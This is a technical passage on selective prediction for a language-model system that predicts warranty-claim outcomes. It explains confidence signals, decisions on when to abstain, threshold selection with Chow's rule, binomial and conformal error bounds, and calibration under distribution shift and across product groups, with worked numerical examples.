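Court cases resemble warranty disputes more than quiz questions do. In *The Craft of Selective Prediction*, Santosh, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) used about 11,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. From the facts of a case, their models predicted either which of 14 articles of the European Convention on Human Rights the applicant said the state had violated or which ones the court found it had violated. The training cases were older than the test cases, as they would be in a working system.

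The researchers combined five language models, four confidence measures and four training methods. The best measures used *Monte Carlo dropout*, which runs a model repeatedly with different parts randomly switched off and checks how much its predictions vary. These measures beat the plain probability on every version of the task, whereas Varshney and colleagues had found that dropout's advantage depended on the task. The method requires many runs and access to the model's internals, so the retailer couldn't use it with a typical hosted model.

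More accurate models did not always have more reliable confidence estimates. The largest model was more accurate than its smaller version but overconfident on the harder tasks. Models that had seen more of this court's text before training also tended to be more overconfident. Santosh and colleagues suggest that these models had learned accidental patterns in the documents.

They also warn that this is not true prediction. The court often finalises its statement of the facts only after it knows the outcome, so the wording may reveal the outcome. The retailer could make the same mistake if its staff summarise each claim after deciding it, because they will probably mention the laundrette when it was the reason for rejection and leave it out otherwise. A model tested on those summaries would seem more accurate, and its confidence more reliable, than it would on new claims. The retailer should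 test it on the claims as customers submitted them.

### Agreement across repeated drafts

The system can also have the model answer the same question several times, with some randomness, and check how often the answers agree. For a claim with two outcomes, the confidence is simply the share of drafts that give the more common one. Open-ended answers need an extra step because "in Paris" and "the French capital" mean the same thing. *Semantic entropy* groups the answers by meaning and computes

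$$H = -\sum_{g} p_g \log p_g$$

where $p_g$ is the share of answers in group $g$. If 18 of 20 drafts say "upheld" and two say "rejected", $H$ is 0.33. An even split gives 0.69, the highest possible value for two groups.

Repeated drafts can expose a misread date, because the model may read it correctly on other attempts. In at least one setting, they also identify wrong answers better than token probabilities do. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared average token probability with semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning, on factual questions without retrieved documents. When the system withheld the same number of answers under each method, 59% of the withheld answers were wrong using token probability and 85% using semantic entropy.

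Generating twenty drafts takes roughly 20 times as much computation as generating one, and the system must also compare open-ended answers for meaning. The retailer could limit this computation by sampling multiple drafts only when a claim has passed the earlier checks.

Agreement between drafts measures whether an answer is stable, but a stable answer can be wrong. All 20 drafts for the laundrette claim would use the same five precedents, so 19 of them might well give "upheld" even if that answer is wrong. Agreement can also be a poorer guide to correctness in unfamiliar cases, as Zhou and colleagues found with irrelevant documents.

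### The model's verdict on its own answer

A cheaper option is to show the model its draft and ask whether it is correct. Phalod's version ends the prompt so that the next word should be "True" or "False", and then computes

$$c_{\text{SV}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\ell_{\text{True}} - \ell_{\text{False}})}}$$

where $\ell_{\text{True}}$ and $\ell_{\text{False}}$ are the model's raw scores for the two words. This takes one more pass through the model, but the model doesn't have to write anything.

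Phalod tested five small models on two multiple-choice question sets. ARC-Challenge contains difficult science questions, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions. The table gives the share of questions Qwen-7B could answer while keeping its error rate at or below 10%.

| Confidence signal | ARC-Challenge | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.9% | 0.4% |
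| Model's verdict on its answer | 46.3% | 0.3% |
| Total token probability | 33.4% | 11.8% |

The increase from 0.9% to 46.3% looks enormous, but mostly because average token probability was such a poor signal. Using the total instead already reached 33.4% with no extra pass. With an error limit of 20%, the total was slightly better than the verdict, at 67.9% and 66.6%. (The total also selects the answer in its row, so some of its advantage may come from better answers.)

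On TruthfulQA, the verdict did not help at that error limit, and for some models it was harmful. TinyLlama's verdicts had an AUROC of 0.363, so its wrong answers usually got more confidence than its right ones. For a smaller Qwen model, rewording the verification prompt raised the AUROC from 0.548 to 0.620.

Phalod suggests that a model may detect a slip in its reasoning but miss a false assumption, though the two tests differ in too many ways to establish this. If it's true, the verdict could help with the misread dates but is less likely to help with the laundrette claim, because the model would probably repeat the assumption that led it to answer "upheld".

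The model can also assess itself before it drafts an answer. In *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026), the model lists the information it needs, rates its confidence in each item, and answers only if the average is high enough. The method takes three prompts per question. Şenol tested it on all 817 TruthfulQA questions with 11 models, including GPT-5.5. At a threshold of 0.90, wrong answers fell from 13.1% to 8.9% of all questions, and the models answered 87.6% of the questions.

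Those averages imply that the method withheld about 34 wrong answers and about 68 right ones. Şenol similarly classes 69% of the abstentions as "lost value". Random abstention would have done worse, since about 87% of the answers it withheld would have been right. But if a right answer scores one point and an abstention scores zero, the method raises the total score only when a wrong answer loses more than about two points.

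### Answering again without the retrieved text

The remaining signal compares the draft with the answer the model gives when it is given only the question. This requires generating at least one more draft. If the two answers differ, the retrieved text changed the answer, but it could have either corrected a mistake or introduced one.

*Trust or Abstain?* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes SABER, a system that separately estimates whether the model's answer from its own knowledge and its answer from the retrieved text are right. The model reasons three times from each source, then assesses each attempt. Two small predictors use the model's internal states from these steps to estimate the probability that each answer is correct. If only one probability reaches the threshold, SABER gives that answer. If both do, it gives the more probable one, and if neither does, it can abstain.

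For about 69,000 pairs of questions and texts, the researchers recorded whether each of four small models was right with and without the text. They used these records to train and test the predictors. With Llama-3.1-8B, SABER answered 65.0% of the questions and got 16.2% of those wrong. The best method that relied only on prompts answered 59.8% and got 28.8% of those wrong.

The comparison favours SABER because its predictors learned from labelled examples in the same five datasets used for testing, while the prompts had no such training. The comparison also doesn't show how the predictors would do on an unfamiliar kind of question. SABER needs at least six drafts and access to the model's internal states.

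The warranty system couldn't use the decision rule from Zhu and colleagues' SABER unchanged. When only the answer from the model's own knowledge seems reliable, SABER gives that answer, but the warranty system should abstain because it has to base its predictions on precedents. A change in the answer when the precedents are removed wouldn't count against the draft, because without them the model has almost no basis for predicting this retailer's decisions. Comparing the answers with and without precedents is more useful for auditing. If removing five irrelevant appliance decisions changes the prediction for a scooter, those decisions were influencing the model without supporting an answer.

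### Training a model to abstain

With all of these signals, a gate outside the model decides whether to answer. Developers can instead train the model to make this decision. TruthRL, for example, gives the model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer.

To compare the two approaches at equal coverage, Zhang and colleagues measured how many questions each trained model answered, and then set a threshold on an ordinary model so that it answered the same number. They split the resulting error rate into parts:

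$$r(c) = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}$$

Here $c$ is the coverage and $r_0$ is the starting model's error rate when it answers everything. $G_{\text{dis}}$ is the share of the withheld answers that would have been wrong. $G_{\text{ans}}$ is the net number of wrong answers that the method turned into right ones, divided by the number of questions answered.

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and a gate withholds 30 answers, 25 of them wrong. That leaves 15 errors among 70 answers, an error rate of 21.4%. If training also corrected four of those 15 errors, the rate would fall to 11/70, or 15.7%. This further drop would come from better answers, with no improvement in deciding when to abstain.

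The researchers found something close to this. Across three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions, 84.3% of TruthRL's abstentions replaced wrong answers, compared with 84.6% for a threshold on semantic entropy. TruthRL's advantage came from answering more accurately, so they trained the same starting models only to answer accurately and applied a threshold to them. They also tried a *probe*, a small classifier that estimates from the model's internal states whether an answer is right.

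The table gives the average error rate among answered questions. Each row compares a method of training models to abstain against thresholds set to the same coverage.

| Training method | Trained to abstain | Starting model, semantic entropy | Trained for accuracy, semantic entropy | Trained for accuracy, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 27.4% | 26.0% |
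| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 25.5% | 22.6% |

The evidence for training a model to abstain comes from TruthRL, whose error rate was 4.4 points lower than that of the same starting model with a threshold. Accuracy training plus a probe was only about a point better on average, and TruthRL was slightly ahead on two of the three models across the versions tested. Using a model trained to abstain also requires no repeated drafts or access to its internal states. A probe needs labelled answers, and the developer has to refit it after training the model further.

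The main advantage of a threshold is that an operator can change it in seconds, while a model trained to abstain has fairly fixed coverage. Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining, and in eight of nine settings coverage varied by less than five points. Thresholds also work with any improvement in the answering model. However, accuracy training often made the model's own confidence signals less informative, especially for Llama. The probe remained more informative because the researchers refitted it.

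A threshold is the better choice for the retailer, because the retailer will want to adjust the system's caution as it learns what mistakes cost, and will keep adding to its store of decisions. The study also tested only what models had learned in training, so its results may not carry over to answers based on retrieved documents. Joren and colleagues tried to train Mistral to abstain when the text was insufficient, but the training made it abstain less often.

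### Combining the signals in one score

The retailer now has a distance, a sufficiency verdict and a confidence for each claim. Joren and colleagues' formula for combining the last two extends easily to all three:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}, \qquad z = w_0 + w_d\,d + w_s\,s + w_c\,c$$

Here $d$ is the distance to the fifth-nearest decision, $s$ is 1 if the precedents are sufficient and 0 if not, and $c$ is the share of 20 drafts that agree with the prediction. Suppose that fitting the formula to past claims gives $w_0 = -1$, $w_d = -5$, $w_s = 1$ and $w_c = 6$. For the home washing machine, with 18 of 20 drafts in agreement,

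$$z = -1 - 5(0.62) + 1(1) + 6(0.90) = 2.3$$

and $P$ is 0.91. The table gives the results for all three claims, and for a version of the home claim in which the model often misreads the dates. The system answers when $P$ is at least 0.80.

| Claim | $d$ | $s$ | $c$ | $z$ | $P$ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home washing machine | 0.62 | 1 | 0.90 | 2.30 | 0.91 | Answers |
| Same claim, dates often misread | 0.62 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.62 | Abstains |
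| Laundrette | 0.63 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.55 | 0.82 | Answers |
| Electric scooter | 1.03 | 0 | 0.70 | −1.95 | 0.12 | Abstains |

The score is right for three of the four but wrongly passes the laundrette claim, because the close precedents and the agreement between drafts together outweigh the failed sufficiency check.

The retailer could give sufficiency more weight. With $w_0 = -2$ and $w_s = 2$, the scores for the two home claims stay the same, the laundrette's falls to 0.63, and all four decisions are correct. But a near miss with even more familiar wording, at a distance of 0.40 and with all 20 drafts in agreement, would still score 0.88. The sufficiency check would effectively become a veto, blocking every claim with insufficient precedents however close they are and however much the drafts agree, only if $w_0$ were below −4.61 and $w_s$ were raised to match.

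The fitting data can also produce bad weights. If near misses are rare among the past claims, the fitted formula may give sufficiency little weight. Lucky guesses can have a similar effect. Suppose 70% of all disputes end in "upheld" and the model usually predicts "upheld" when it has no basis to judge a claim. Most of those predictions will be right, so a formula fitted to right and wrong answers will give little weight to missing support. The retailer should include unsupported claims in the fitting data and label them as cases for abstention whatever their outcome.

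### When separate vetoes are safer

With separate vetoes, the system answers only if every check passes. Suppose the retailer requires a distance of at most 0.70, sufficient precedents and agreement of at least 0.80. The home claim passes, the misread version fails on agreement, the laundrette claim fails on sufficiency, and the scooter claim fails all three.

Vetoes suit conditions that a prediction requires, such as sufficient precedents. They are also safer when a signal can be badly wrong in the cases that matter most, as confidence can be on unfamiliar questions. They need less data than weighting the signals does, since a retailer with only a few dozen labelled near misses can't estimate weights reliably. Vetoes also let an auditor see which check stopped a claim.

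Needless abstentions add up when a claim must pass every check separately. If the distance and sufficiency checks each pass 95% of the claims that the system should answer, the agreement check passes 90%, and their mistakes are independent, only about 81% pass all three. Adding the three scores together instead would let the system answer some of the others, such as a claim that is slightly over the distance limit but has sufficient precedents and unanimous drafts.

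A sum makes more sense for signals that are all imperfect measures of the same thing. Token probability, agreement and the model's verdict all estimate whether the draft is right, so a strong result on one can reasonably offset a weak result on another. The retailer can combine those in a logistic score, $P_{\text{conf}}$, and keep the other two checks as vetoes:

$$\text{answer if } d \le 0.70, \quad s = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad P_{\text{conf}} \ge t$$

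This order also saves money. The distance check takes microseconds and stops the scooter claim before it reaches the model, and the sufficiency check stops the laundrette claim before the system generates 20 drafts.

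## Setting the threshold between answering and abstaining

The retailer still has to choose $t$, the lowest confidence at which the system answers a claim that has passed the distance and sufficiency checks. With a higher $t$, the system makes fewer errors but withholds more right answers. The retailer can set $t$ by weighing the harm of an error against the harm of an abstention, or it can fix a maximum error rate and choose the $t$ that lets the system answer the most claims within that limit.

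### Weighing errors against abstentions

Chow (1957) treated the choice as a question of cost. For machines that read characters, Chow assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings and looked for the system with the lowest expected cost. Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs $C_e$ and an abstention costs $C_a$. If an answer has probability $p$ of being wrong, giving it costs $p\,C_e$ on average, so answering is cheaper when

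$$p\,C_e < C_a, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p < \frac{C_a}{C_e}$$

Under Chow's rule, the system should answer only when the probability of error is below the cost of an abstention divided by the cost of a wrong prediction. Suppose a wrong prediction costs the retailer 10, because some claimants will give up good claims and others will pursue hopeless ones. An abstention costs 2, for the time of the employee who reads the claim instead. The probability of error must then be below 2/10, so the threshold $t$ for the probability of being correct is 0.80.

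To test this, the retailer takes 1,000 past claims that passed both checks, ranks them by confidence and splits them into five bands of 200. It then counts the wrong predictions in each band. In each row, the last three columns show the results if the system answers the claims in that band and every band above it.

| Band | Errors | Error rate in the band | Coverage | Selective risk | Total cost |
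|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most confident) | 6 | 3% | 20% | 3% | 1,660 |
| 2 | 14 | 7% | 40% | 5% | 1,400 |
| 3 | 30 | 15% | 60% | 8.3% | 1,300 |
| 4 | 60 | 30% | 80% | 13.75% | 1,500 |
| 5 (least confident) | 100 | 50% | 100% | 21% | 2,100 |

At 60% coverage, the system makes 50 errors and abstains 400 times, for a total penalty of 50 × 10 + 400 × 2 = 1,300, the lowest in the table. Abstaining every time would give a penalty of 2,000, slightly less than answering every time.

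Chow's rule selects the same three bands because their error rates are below 20%. The rule applies to each band's own error rate, which is easy to confuse with the selective risk column. The fourth band has an error rate of 30%, so the rule excludes it even though selective risk at 80% coverage is only 13.75%. Answering the fourth band's 200 claims gives a total loss of 600, compared with 400 for abstaining on them.

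Abstentions can have different costs too. Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, derive the threshold from four separate values, one for each combination of answering or abstaining with a draft that is right or wrong. Written in costs, with $C_r$ for a right answer, $C_n$ for a needless abstention and $C_j$ for withholding a wrong answer, it is

$$t = \frac{C_e - C_j}{(C_n - C_r) + (C_e - C_j)}$$

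With the retailer's figures, the threshold is 8/(2 + 8) = 0.80, as before. If the loss is 3 for a needless abstention and 1 for withholding a wrong answer, the threshold falls to 9/(3 + 9) = 0.75, and the system answers slightly more often.

One kind of error may also do more harm than the other. If a wrong "rejected" carries a penalty of 20 because it discourages people with valid claims, the system should predict "rejected" only when the chance of error is below 10%, while the limit for "upheld" stays at 20%. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) also proposes a separate threshold for each class, but its reason is that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and abstentions when the estimated probabilities are wrong.

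Chow's rule cannot replace the check for sufficient precedents. Suppose 70% of scooter disputes end in "upheld" and the model always predicts "upheld", so its error rate is 30%. If the penalty for abstaining were 4 instead of 2, the limit would be 40%, and the system would answer every scooter claim under the rule, even with no relevant precedent. With two possible outcomes, predicting the more likely one is wrong at most half the time, so the rule alone would never lead the system to abstain once the penalty for abstaining reached half the penalty for an error.

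### Using confidence scores that are not accurate probabilities

A threshold of 0.80 makes sense only if answers with a confidence of 0.80 are right about 80% of the time. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the exact probability is unnecessary away from the threshold. With a cost ratio of 0.2, the system should answer whether its prediction is 88% or 96% likely to be right.

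It is also not enough for probabilities to be right on average, because they can still be useless for choosing between answers. Subramani and colleagues give the example of an estimator that assigns every answer the model's overall accuracy. In the warranty example, this estimator would give every claim a confidence of 0.79, and the system would abstain on all of them at a cost of 2,000.

In their opposite example, an estimator gives 0.75 to every right answer and 0.25 to every wrong one. It separates them perfectly, but a system with a threshold of 0.80 would never answer. The retailer should therefore choose $t$ from the error rates it observes on past claims, as in the table, and use whatever value that gives. This method only requires the score to rank the claims well.

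### Fixing a maximum error rate

Costs can be hard to state, especially in the same units. A retailer may not know how many minutes of an employee's time equal one abandoned claim. The retailer may find it easier to set a maximum selective risk and have the system answer as many claims as possible within that limit. Or it may have staff for only 400 of every 1,000 claims, so the system has to answer the other 600 with as few errors as possible.

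In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved that these three problems have the same form of solution. The system ranks cases by their probability of error and answers those below a cut-off. It may have to choose at random among cases exactly at the cut-off.

The cut-off itself can differ a great deal. Suppose the retailer sets a maximum selective risk of 10%. The first three bands contain 50 errors among 600 claims, so the system has room for more. It can add a quarter of the fourth band, which brings about 15 errors among 50 claims:

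$$\frac{50 + 15}{600 + 50} = 10\%$$

The limit holds on average, but each of the last 50 predictions has a 30% chance of being wrong. The system would withhold them under Chow's rule, because answering them costs 150 and abstaining costs 100. A retailer that sets only an average limit should also check the error rate among the claims it answers with the least confidence.

### Risk–coverage curves

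The table's coverage and selective-risk columns give five points on a *risk–coverage curve*, which plots selective risk at every possible coverage. The curve starts low and rises towards the model's overall error rate if the score is useful, but stays roughly flat at that rate if the score is unrelated to correctness.

Researchers often summarise the risk-coverage curve by the area under it, where a smaller area is better. According to Franc and colleagues, this area is the expected selective risk if someone picks the coverage uniformly at random. An operator chooses the coverage deliberately, so the score with the smaller area can be the worse choice.

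Suppose the retailer compares its score with a second one on the same 1,000 claims. The average of the five points is a rough estimate of the area.

| Coverage | Selective risk, first score | Selective risk, second score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| 40% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| 60% | 8.3% | 10.0% |
| 80% | 13.75% | 14.5% |
| 100% | 21.0% | 21.0% |
| Average | 10.2% | 9.8% |

The second score has the smaller average because it does very well on the most confident claims. At 60% coverage, however, it results in 60 errors, compared with 50 for the first score. Its lowest total cost, 1,340 at 40% coverage, is also higher than the first score's lowest total cost.

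Subramani and colleagues found a similar problem in real results. They measured how useful a confidence estimate is for deciding which answers to trust, on a scale where 1 is as good as knowing which answers are right. They did this at every threshold and took the area under the resulting curve as the overall score. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, six models' own probabilities had an average overall score of 0.72. But the score was 0.90 for thresholds below one-third and only 0.54 for thresholds above two-thirds, which include the retailer's 0.80.

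A classifier trained on the models' internal states raised the overall score to 0.83. The gain was 0.01 in the low range and 0.26 in the high range, so a builder who looked only at the overall score would underestimate the improvement for a cautious system and overestimate it for a permissive one.

### An upper bound on the error rate

The observed selective risk of 8.3% comes from one set of 600 answered claims, and the true risk could be higher. To promise a maximum risk, the retailer needs an upper bound that accounts for sampling error. It also needs to calculate that bound on claims it didn't use to fit the confidence score, because a score usually performs better on the data used to fit it.

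Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, use a bound based on the binomial distribution. If a system makes $k$ errors in $n$ answers, the bound is the value of $b$ that solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j}\, b^j (1-b)^{n-j} = \delta$$

The left side is the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer errors if the true error rate is $b$. With $\delta = 0.05$, if the true rate were above $b$, $k$ or fewer errors would occur less than 5% of the time. For 50 errors in 600 answers, $b$ is 10.4%, so the retailer can't promise an error rate of at most 10% at this coverage, even though the observed rate was 8.3%.

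The upper bound on the error rate is especially loose for small samples. If the system answers 20 claims without an error, the bound is still 14%. It takes 29 correct answers in a row to bring the bound below 10%.

This calculation is valid for one threshold chosen in advance. A builder who tries many thresholds and keeps the best result is more likely to get a good result by chance. According to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), without a correction, the probability of at least one false approval can approach 1 as the number of tests grows.

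The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides $\delta$ by the number of thresholds. With five thresholds and $\delta = 0.05$, each bound uses 0.01.

| Coverage | Observed risk | Upper bound, one threshold | Upper bound, corrected for five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.0% | 5.8% | 7.1% |
| 40% | 5.0% | 7.2% | 8.1% |
| 60% | 8.3% | 10.4% | 11.3% |
| 80% | 13.75% | 15.9% | 16.8% |
| 100% | 21.0% | 23.2% | 24.2% |

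Geifman and El-Yaniv keep the correction small by using a binary search. It starts in the middle of the ranking and repeatedly halves the remaining range, so for 1,000 cases it tries only 10 thresholds and divides $\delta$ by 10. They tested the method on a classifier of small images with six error limits from 1% to 6%. On new images, the error rate stayed below the computed bound every time.

*Fixed-sequence testing*, described in *Learn then Test* (2021), can avoid dividing $\delta$. The builder must list the thresholds in a fixed order before looking at the calibration data, then test each at the full $\delta$ and stop at the first failure. The procedure can approve a bad threshold only if it passes the first bad one on the list, which has a probability of at most $\delta$ however many others follow.

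Suppose the retailer wants to promise an error rate of at most 8% and tests thresholds in order, starting with the strictest. The first two pass, with bounds of 5.8% at 20% coverage and 7.2% at 40%. The third fails with a bound of 10.4%, so the system answers 40% of claims. With the Bonferroni correction, the bound at 40% coverage is 8.1%, so the system could answer only 20%. If the strictest threshold covers too few claims to pass, the procedure stops without approving any threshold.

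Salem and colleagues tried 100 thresholds on multiple-choice science questions, each at the full $\delta$ of 0.05, and kept the most permissive one whose error bound was at most 10%. The measured error rate exceeded 10% in 9% to 11% of 500 trials, about twice the intended 5%. Their failure to correct for trying many thresholds may explain part of this excess. It is a more likely cause than the one they give, a small calibration set of about 586 questions, because the binomial bound already allows for sample size. They also measured each error rate on a limited set of test questions, so chance could have pushed some results above 10% when the true rate was below it.

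### Conformal risk control

*Conformal risk control* makes a different kind of promise. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, choose a setting $\lambda$, where a higher value means more caution, so that the average loss on the next case is at most $\alpha$. If $\hat{R}_n(\lambda)$ is the average loss on $n$ calibration cases and $B$ is the largest possible loss, the method picks the smallest $\lambda$ for which

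$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat{R}_n(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

The second term treats the next case as if it will turn out as badly as possible. The method requires a loss that never rises as the system becomes more cautious.

The retailer could count a loss of 1 when the system gives a wrong answer and 0 when it answers correctly or abstains. More abstention can only reduce this loss, so the method applies. With 1,000 claims and an $\alpha$ of 6%, answering the first three bands gives (50 + 1)/1,001 = 5.1%, which is below $\alpha$, but adding the fourth raises the figure to 11.1%.

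But this limits wrong answers as a share of all claims, including those on which the system abstains. A system that answered one claim in ten and got half of those wrong would have a loss of 5% and meet the limit, although its selective risk would be 50%. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. A retailer that calibrates once and gets an unlucky set may have a loss above the limit, and conformal risk control doesn't bound the probability of this, whereas a binomial bound limits it to $\delta$.

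Selective risk itself breaks the method's requirement, because abstaining on a right answer leaves a higher share of errors among the rest. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the expected loss can then come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever limit the builder sets. (Salem and colleagues call their binomial procedure "conformal risk control", which can confuse readers, since the original method uses no binomial bound.)

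Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, extends the guarantee to selective prediction with a loss of 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and $\alpha$ for an abstention. Its average is at most $\alpha$ exactly when selective risk is at most $\alpha$. For the first three warranty bands and a limit of 10%, the average is

$$\frac{50 \times 1 + 550 \times 0 + 400 \times 0.1}{1{,}000} = 0.09$$

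which passes, as it should for a selective risk of 8.3%.

This loss still rises when the system withholds a right answer. To handle this, Angelopoulos and colleagues earlier proposed replacing each case's loss with the highest value it takes at that threshold or any stricter one. That keeps the guarantee, but here the system would never answer. The strictest threshold abstains on every case, so every replaced loss is at least 0.1, and adding the allowance for the next case takes the total above 0.1. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this approach with adjusting only the average loss. The second approach is less severe and would allow 60% coverage in the warranty example, but its guarantee holds only in the limit as the calibration set grows.

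Angelopoulos's new approach adds an allowance for how unstable the chosen threshold is. Let $K$ be the largest number of places the threshold moves in the ranking when one case is left out. The average loss is then at most

$$\alpha + \frac{2\max(\alpha, 1-\alpha)\,E[K]}{n+1}$$

If $K$ averages 5, the allowance for 1,000 claims and a 10% limit is 0.009. Dividing by coverage converts this to selective risk, adding about 1.5 percentage points at 60% coverage. The allowance is small when the score ranks errors well. It grows when the running error rate stays close to the limit over a long stretch of the ranking, because leaving out one case can then move the threshold far. A builder can estimate the average of $K$ by repeatedly resampling the calibration data.

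For the retailer, fixed-sequence testing with binomial bounds is simpler, and it limits the right quantity at a stated confidence level. Conformal risk control would suit a retailer that cares more about the total number of wrong predictions it sends out.

### When future cases differ from the calibration cases

All of these guarantees assume that future cases resemble the calibration cases. The binomial bound requires independent draws from the same distribution. Conformal risk control requires the calibration cases and the next case to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) lists exchangeability as a condition of its main theorem.

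An out-of-domain case breaks this assumption. Suppose the retailer starts selling scooters, and 100 scooter claims slip past every check alongside the 600 claims that the system should answer. The model gets half of them wrong. Selective risk becomes

$$\frac{50 + 50}{600 + 100} = 14.3\%$$

The calibration claims included no scooters, so the observed 8.3% and the upper bound of 10.4% don't measure the risk on scooter claims. Calibrating on more household appliances would tighten the bound but wouldn't make it more relevant to scooters. Adding 25 scooter claims, about 4% of those answered, would bring selective risk to 10%. If every unsupported answer counts as an error, including those that happen to be correct, the 100 scooter claims raise selective risk to 150/700, or 21.4%.

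This is why the distance gate matters even when the confidence threshold has a guarantee. If the gate had caught 90 of the 100 scooter claims, the other 10 would have added about five errors, and selective risk would have been 55/610, or 9.0%.

A change in the mix of familiar claims can also raise the selective risk. If claims like those in the third band become twice as common, the system answers 800 claims and makes 6 + 14 + 60 = 80 errors. Its selective risk rises to 10%, although each band is as reliable as before. If the retailer can estimate the new mix, it can predict this increase by counting each third-band claim twice during calibration. Angelopoulos and colleagues also extend conformal risk control to shifts in the data. But reweighting needs some calibration cases of each kind, so it can't help with scooter claims, which are missing from the calibration set.

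Salem and colleagues tested several ways of moving a threshold to new data. They calibrated a Llama model on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of academic subjects, and applied it to the easier science questions of ARC-Challenge. The table shows coverage by the number of labelled ARC questions they had.

| Calibration data | 25 | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old questions only | 28.8% | 28.7% | 28.7% | 28.8% |
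| Old questions, reweighted | 37.8% | 37.7% | 37.7% | 37.7% |
| New questions only | 0% | 27.7% | 55.9% | 70.4% |
| Old and new pooled | 32.7% | 33.7% | 35.8% | 41.7% |

Calibrating on 100 labelled examples from the new questions alone worked much better than any method that used the old ones. With 500, coverage matched the 69.5% that the model reached when all its calibration data came from ARC. For two other models, the old threshold allowed no answers. A transfer between two sets of open-ended questions also gave zero coverage with every method. So when the retailer enters a new market, it will probably do better to label 100 or more new claims than to adjust its old threshold.

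A builder can also break the assumption by changing the system. When Salem and colleagues changed the prompt to ask a Qwen model for step-by-step reasoning but kept the old threshold, its selective risk rose to 20.3%, twice the limit. Recalibrating with the new prompt lowered it to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67.4% to 36.0%. A more formal wording of the original prompt made little difference. The retailer can't tell beforehand which changes are harmless, so it should recalibrate after any change to the model, the prompt or the earlier checks, and monitor for shifts after release.

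Mistakes in the calibration labels are less dangerous if they are random. When Salem and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels, coverage fell from 84.9% to 56.6% and violations of the limit disappeared, because the flipped labels made the model look less accurate. Mistakes in one direction could make the model look more accurate than it is. If the retailer's staff tend to accept the system's prediction when they record an outcome, the calibration data will contain too few errors and the threshold will be too permissive.

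### Separate thresholds for different groups

A system can also meet a limit on its overall error rate while making errors much more often on one group. Suppose the retailer's 1,000 calibration claims divide as follows.

| Product | Claims | Answered | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large appliances | 700 | 560 (80%) | 38 (6.8%) |
| Small appliances | 300 | 40 (13%) | 12 (30%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 600 (60%) | 50 (8.3%) |

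People with small appliances seldom get a prediction, and almost a third of the predictions they do get are wrong. If small appliances become a larger share of the claims, the overall error rate will rise.

In a July 2026 study, Salem and colleagues calibrated one threshold on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard science questions, then tested it on a mix in which half the questions were hard. The overall error rate exceeded the 10% limit in 47% of trials for Qwen, 32% for Llama and 15% for Google's Gemma. With a separate threshold for each level of difficulty, it exceeded the limit in 0%, 0% and 11% of trials, respectively.

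They had defined difficulty by the same confidence score that the threshold used, which could have produced the effect by itself, so they repeated the test using a different model's score to define difficulty. The single threshold still failed in 31% to 39% of trials, compared with 2% to 7% for separate thresholds.

Separate thresholds need enough data in every group, and testing several groups raises the same problem of multiple chances as testing several thresholds. Salem and colleagues address both problems with a hierarchy of groups, which for the retailer might run from all claims, to small appliances, to coffee machines. Their method sets thresholds for the narrowest groups first, dividing $\delta$ by the number of groups. If a claim fails its narrowest group's threshold, or that group has too little data to set one, the system tries the next group up. The method calibrates each broader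 threshold only on the cases that the narrower groups left unanswered, since these cases tend to be harder.

On the science questions, this lowered coverage considerably.

| Model | Coverage, one threshold | Coverage, hierarchy | Trials over the limit, one threshold | Trials over the limit, hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 84.9% | 47.8% | 11.0% | 0% |
| Llama | 69.5% | 47.5% | 9.0% | 0% |
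| Gemma | 29.4% | 8.4% | 9.4% | 3.0% |

Most of the improvement came from answering less. When Salem and colleagues set a single threshold to the same coverage as the hierarchy, it protected the worst-off group about equally well in five of six comparisons. The exception was Gemma on the shifted mix, where the worst group exceeded the limit in 8.6% of trials with the single threshold and 5.4% with the hierarchy. The hierarchy also finds a safe coverage automatically, whereas the single threshold had to be given the hierarchy's coverage. On MMLU-Pro, the models were so inaccurate that the method mostly abstained or failed to protect every group.

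Keeping each group's error rate within the limit can also leave some groups with almost no answers. To promise at most 10% errors on small appliances, the retailer would need a stricter threshold for them, which would probably lower their coverage below 13%. If no threshold meets the limit, the system will abstain on all small-appliance claims and still comply, because a group with no answers has no errors. Salem and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring how often each group gets an answer as well as how often the answers are wrong. The retailer might accept low coverage for coffee machines if an employee decides those claims within a day, but not if their owners wait weeks while owners of washing machines get an immediate prediction. If the low coverage is unacceptable, the retailer needs more small-appliance precedents or a better model, because changing the threshold doesn't make the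 existing predictions more accurate.

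## What the system should return when it abstains

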